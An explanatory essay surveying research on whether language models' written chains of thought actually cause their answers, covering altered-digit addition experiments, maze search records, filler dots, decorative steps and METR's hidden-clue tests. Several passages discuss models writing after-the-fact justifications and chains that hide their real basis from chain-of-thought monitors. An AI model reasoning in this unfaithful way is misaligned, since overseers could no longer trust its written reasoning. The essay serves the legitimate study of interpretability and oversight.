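Written steps are easier to experiment on than activations, because anyone can read and change them. Some researchers therefore look for reasoning in the text. They count a chain of thought as reasoning only if the answer depends on its steps in the way the text describes. If a model is asked whether Max is bright and writes "Max is a tumpus, so Max is a rompus, so Max is bright" before answering "yes", the "yes" has to come from those steps.

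Whether the steps are valid is a separate question from whether the answer depends on them. Suppose a model picks "yes" because "bright" occurs more often than "dull", and then writes a valid proof. The answer would be the same without the proof. Another model writes "Max is a wumpus, so Max is a vumpus, so Max is dull" and answers "no". Its first step is invalid, but the answer depends on it. Saparov and He's line-by-line checker would pass the first chain and fail the second, while a test of dependence would do the opposite.

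### Adding three-digit numbers

People also write steps they didn't use to get the answer. Someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7 probably remembers the answer and fills in the steps afterwards. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, gives this example and tests whether a reasoning model does the same. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might be able to do it without writing anything, so it was unclear whether the model uses the steps it writes.

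The model usually splits up the second number and adds its parts one at a time. The researchers turned this habit into a fixed text and produced 256 chains that differ only in their numbers. For 111 + 435, the main part consists of three sums and two statements of the total:

| Place in the chain | What the model writes there |
|---|---|
| First sum | 111 + 400 = 511 |
| Second sum | 511 + 30 = 541 |
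| Third sum | 541 + 5 = 546 |
| First statement of the total | "So the sum is 546" |
| Second statement of the total | A reminder to give the user only the number 546 |

Kang and colleagues then changed a digit in the chain and recorded the next number the model wrote. If the second sum begins with 611 instead of 511, for example, a model that works from the text should write 641. The model wrote the number that matched the change 39.3% of the time on average across five places in the chain, and 21.1% of the time for the second sum. Even where it only had to copy the total after "So the sum is", it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one. They conclude that when the model wrote the original total, it had arrived at it independently of the chain.

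An appendix to the paper complicates this. The number 511 appears as the result of the first sum and again at the start of the second. When the researchers changed only the first copy to 611, the model wrote 641 in 9.4% of cases, and when they changed only the second, it did so in 21.1%. When they changed both, it wrote 641 every time, even though 111 + 400 isn't 611. Altering only the second statement of the total never changed the answer shown to the user, while altering both statements changed it 99.2% of the time.

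The low rates therefore partly measure how the model handles a contradiction. A careful person who read "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =" would suspect a slip and might well write 541. Kang and colleagues instead think that when the copies disagree, the model usually works out the intermediate sum from the original problem, which would make the written step a justification.

In a second experiment, the model could continue freely after the altered number. Two people sorted 60 of the continuations into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted all 3,072.

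| What the model did | Example | People's count | Claude's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: it pointed out the error and fixed it | 112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: it carried the error into the final answer | 352 + 70 = 822, 822 + 5 = 827, so the sum is 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: it added a step that led back to the right answer | 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325, so the sum is 427 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
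| Override: it carried the error through the sums but gave the right total | 598 + 3 = 601, so the sum is 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The percentages for people are rough because their 60 examples came from only five additions, with 12 alterations each. Kang and colleagues count correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. Override fits this description well, since nothing in the altered sums leads to 901. Recovery fits it less clearly. In the example, the altered text has 500 where the calculation needed 100, and the model continued with "− 325". It could have found 325 by subtracting the 175 in the question from 500, without knowing that the total is 427.

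The researchers point out that corrections are ambiguous too. The model may reject 812 because it has checked that sum, or because 812 conflicts with a final answer it has already computed. They also criticise a common measure of faithfulness, which counts how often the final answer stays the same despite an error in the steps. By that measure, a model that finds and corrects the error appears to ignore its own text.

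### Interventions that change the mechanism

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model normally relies on its steps but stops relying on a number that looks wrong. They tested this on the second sum. First, they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the number's position, one layer at a time. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, but those in earlier and later layers mostly left the original sum in place.

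Very late replacements probably fail because the model has already used the number. It is more surprising that early replacements fail, since the altered number still has to pass through the middle layers. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers detect the mismatch, and the model then relies less on that position. A replacement in the middle layers happens after this check.

They tested the explanation by controlling the model's attention. From 20 other additions, they recorded how strongly each position in the text drew on each earlier one. They then forced these attention patterns on the model while it processed the altered chains:

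| Attention during the altered chain | Second sum matches the alteration |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Borrowed from unaltered chains | 73.3% |
| Borrowed from other altered chains | 14.7% |

The last row is a control. If borrowed attention patterns had simply disrupted the model, patterns from altered chains should also have raised the rate.

The experiment suggests that the model relies on a written number in ordinary runs but stops relying on it when someone changes it. Altering a step can therefore make it look unused when the model normally uses it. Other researchers had found networks that compensate when an experimenter disables a component, but here changing a single digit was enough to cause compensation. The 73.3% figure combines two artificial changes, so it does not measure ordinary runs. The effect also did not appear where the model first states the total. Both kinds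 of borrowed attention lowered the rate there, and the researchers suspect that the borrowing itself did some damage.

Results also varied between models and prompts. With two other prompts, and in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, most steps were either almost entirely effective or almost entirely idle. The smaller model relied on its steps much more often.

### Search records from the wrong maze

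Subbarao Kambhampati's group avoided the problem of tampering by changing the training text. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), they trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search and a correct path.

The records came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

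$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal in rows and columns, ignoring walls. A cell five moves from the start that is three columns and four rows from the goal gets 5 + 7 = 12. Whenever A\* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and both numbers. A program can replay a record and find the first illegal entry.

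One model trained on mazes with their own search records. A second saw the same mazes and paths, but with each record taken from a different maze. A third saw only the paths. The training mazes had no loops. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which each model found a legal path to the goal:

| Training text | Mazes of the same kind | Loop-free mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
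|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Path and the maze's own record | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Path and another maze's record | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The second model's records were never valid for the maze it was solving. Irrelevant records gave a larger advantage when the researchers trained new models on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of that kind, the model with irrelevant records solved 89.1%, while the model with proper records solved 56.2%. Reinforcement learning later raised the proper-record model to 89.1% as well, but the share of its right answers that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

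These results refute the idea that a search record helps a model only by teaching it to search. They don't show that a model trained on proper records ignores the ones it writes, because two models can solve the same mazes in different ways. Testing this would require altering a record as the model writes it and checking whether the path changes, which risks the side effects that Kang and colleagues found.

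Valmeekam and colleagues also stress that a model sometimes writes an invalid record and still gets the path right. This was rare on familiar mazes. The model trained on loop-free mazes wrote a valid record for 97.7% of the paths it got right, even though a single illegal entry makes a whole record invalid. In a separate experiment, the share of right answers with valid records fell as the problems got harder, from 87.9% on searches of familiar length to 51.8% on the longest ones.

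### Dots in place of words

One possible reason that a record from the wrong maze helps is that every extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, whatever the token is. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had already demonstrated this in an extreme form in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, where they replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots.

In their main task, the model receives a list of short strings of digits and has to say whether the list contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For 31, 42, 58 and 37 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 31, 42 and 37 add up to 10, and so do their second digits. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples.

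Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on strings of three digits. It could solve lists of six strings with or without dots. On lists of 12, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which they describe as close to guessing. Dots make possible a simple method in which each dot's position adds one pair of strings in one layer and checks for a third string that completes the sum in the next. The answer's position then checks whether there was a match at any dot.

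The network learned to use dots only when half its training examples included the written sums of the pairs. Training on dots alone didn't help, and neither did examples in which later steps depended on earlier results. Dots can't replace a long series of dependent steps, because a dot doesn't carry a result into the next pass. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on ordinary questions with dots than without them, so the words in their chains of thought presumably mattered.

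The dots show that a model's answer can depend on having intermediate text without depending on what the text means. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a less extreme possibility, in which the tokens carry results from one pass to the next, but these may not be the results an English reader would find in them. The answer could then depend on every step, and the text could still mislead the reader.

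### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, who are a different group from the one behind the letter experiment, measured the effect of individual steps in larger models. They cut off a chain after the step in question, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability of the answer that the full chain leads to. Then they slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured again. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. If $D_{\text{intact}}$ and $D_{\text{altered}}$ are the two changes in probability, the step's score is

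$$\frac{|D_{\text{intact}}| + |D_{\text{altered}}|}{2}$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.92 to 0.90 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they aren't. The score is the average drop, (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The second comparison raises the score of a step that could support the answer by itself but is redundant when the chain is intact.

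The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of the decorative steps, a model appeared to check its own work.

A low score doesn't prove that a step went unused, however, because the model has to answer immediately after it. An early result in a long calculation may not change that immediate answer, even though later steps depend on the result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues did find that later steps tend to score higher.

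They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains, and the models' accuracy hardly fell. But the remaining steps already contained the results of the missing ones. Once a chain includes "541 + 5 = 546", deleting the step that produced 541 loses nothing. A training experiment is more convincing because the model had to produce a shorter chain itself. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B averaged 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and its accuracy stayed at 88%, so about a third of its original text was unnecessary.

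### The dispute over "thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) draw a general lesson from such results in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that calling the intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful, lacks evidence, gives users false confidence and leads research in unproductive directions. They accept that the text helps the model and don't object to studying how, but they deny that a reader can rely on its apparent meaning.

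Besides the maze experiments, they cite their own work on existing Llama and Qwen models, in which models fine-tuned to answer questions with incorrect intermediate steps did better than models fine-tuned with correct ones. In another of their studies, the long chains from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. They also found that people who saw a chain or a summary of it were more likely to accept an answer, even a wrong one. They therefore recommend that users check the solution itself and that developers stop trying to make the chains look human.

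The finding about trust matters whether or not the steps produce the answer, since a chain that really led to a wrong answer could be just as persuasive. Their argument about the word "aha" is weaker. They write that when a person says "aha", something has changed in the person's mind, whereas a model's next pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read. But this is true of every token in the chain, including the 611s that reliably changed the next sum in Kang's experiment, so whether "aha" has an effect has to be measured.

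Other researchers share the group's concern. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. William Merrill, who co-wrote the dots paper and proved how much written steps can add to a transformer's power, told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be meaningful. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubted that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

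Critics dispute some of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful. In a common type of experiment, researchers add a hint to the question and call the chain unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the chain doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain can leave something out without giving a false account. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that an influential 2023 study of this type tests whether the question affects the answer only through the chain. Even if the question also affects the answer in other ways, the answer could still depend heavily on the chain.

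Even Nwadike and colleagues, who want researchers to judge reasoning by the written steps, agree with Kambhampati and colleagues that plausible steps aren't enough without evidence that the model relied on them. The two groups disagree about how often researchers will find such evidence. Kambhampati's group thinks readable steps are partly accidental, because models imitate human writing, and may become rarer as developers train models only to get right answers.

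### Easy sums and hard clues

The main reply to the addition experiment is that the task was too easy. If GPT-OSS-20B can add three-digit numbers silently, it doesn't need its written sums, which would explain why some of them don't affect the answer. It would have to use its steps on a problem it couldn't solve silently. Kang and colleagues agree that chains probably matter more on harder tasks, but they argue that a hard problem still consists of individually easy steps, so a model could skip some of them or compensate when someone alters them. Both points can be true, since a model may need most of the chain without needing any particular step.

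Difficulty did make a large difference in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. A right answer therefore meant the model had used the clue.

The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin, which comes to 4,056. To measure a clue's difficulty, METR asked each model for the clue's answer without letting it write any steps, and estimated the probability the model assigned to the right number. If this was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

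METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed how the model worked out the clue nor mentioned using one. A stricter standard requires the chain to mention the clue. The models did not reliably meet it, even on difficult clues, and often showed the calculation without mentioning the clue. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains without seeing the clues. o3 recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

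So models usually write out their reasoning when they need to write to do it. But METR judged the runs by what the text contains and didn't alter steps to see whether the answers changed. It also hand-checked only the difficult-clue runs that o3 had labelled unfaithful, so it could have missed unfaithful runs that o3 passed. METR acknowledges that its prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so.

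Even when a model needs its chain, the text may not be informative. Pfau's network needed its dots for the longer lists, but the dots revealed nothing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring. The dots are a special case, however, because the pairs could all be added at once. In a long series of dependent steps, the text has to carry some of the results, but people may not be able to read them.

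### A wumpus problem with two right answers

A synthetic task could avoid both weaknesses of the addition experiment, the optional steps and the contradictions. The experimenter can lengthen the problems until the model does no better than chance without writing. Contradictions are harder to avoid, because in a problem with one right answer, changing a correct step usually makes it conflict with the question. A problem with two right answers doesn't have this difficulty:

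> Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. Every tumpus is a numpus. Every rompus is bright. Every numpus is loud. Max is a wumpus. Name one property that Max has.

If the model writes "Max is a rompus", the experimenter can change this to "Max is a numpus", which is also true, so the altered chain contains no error for the model to detect. A model that relies on the written step should then answer "loud", while one that had already computed "bright" should still give that answer. In practice, both branches would have to be much longer, so that the model couldn't find either property without writing out the steps.

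Even a clear result would hold only for that model on problems of about that length. The same model might depend on its written steps in a ten-step problem and ignore them in a three-step one. The result would be even harder to extend to the mathematical proofs that started the current argument, because nobody knows which steps of those proofs the model could have done without writing them down. Outside researchers can't alter those models' steps to find out, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw chains of thought.
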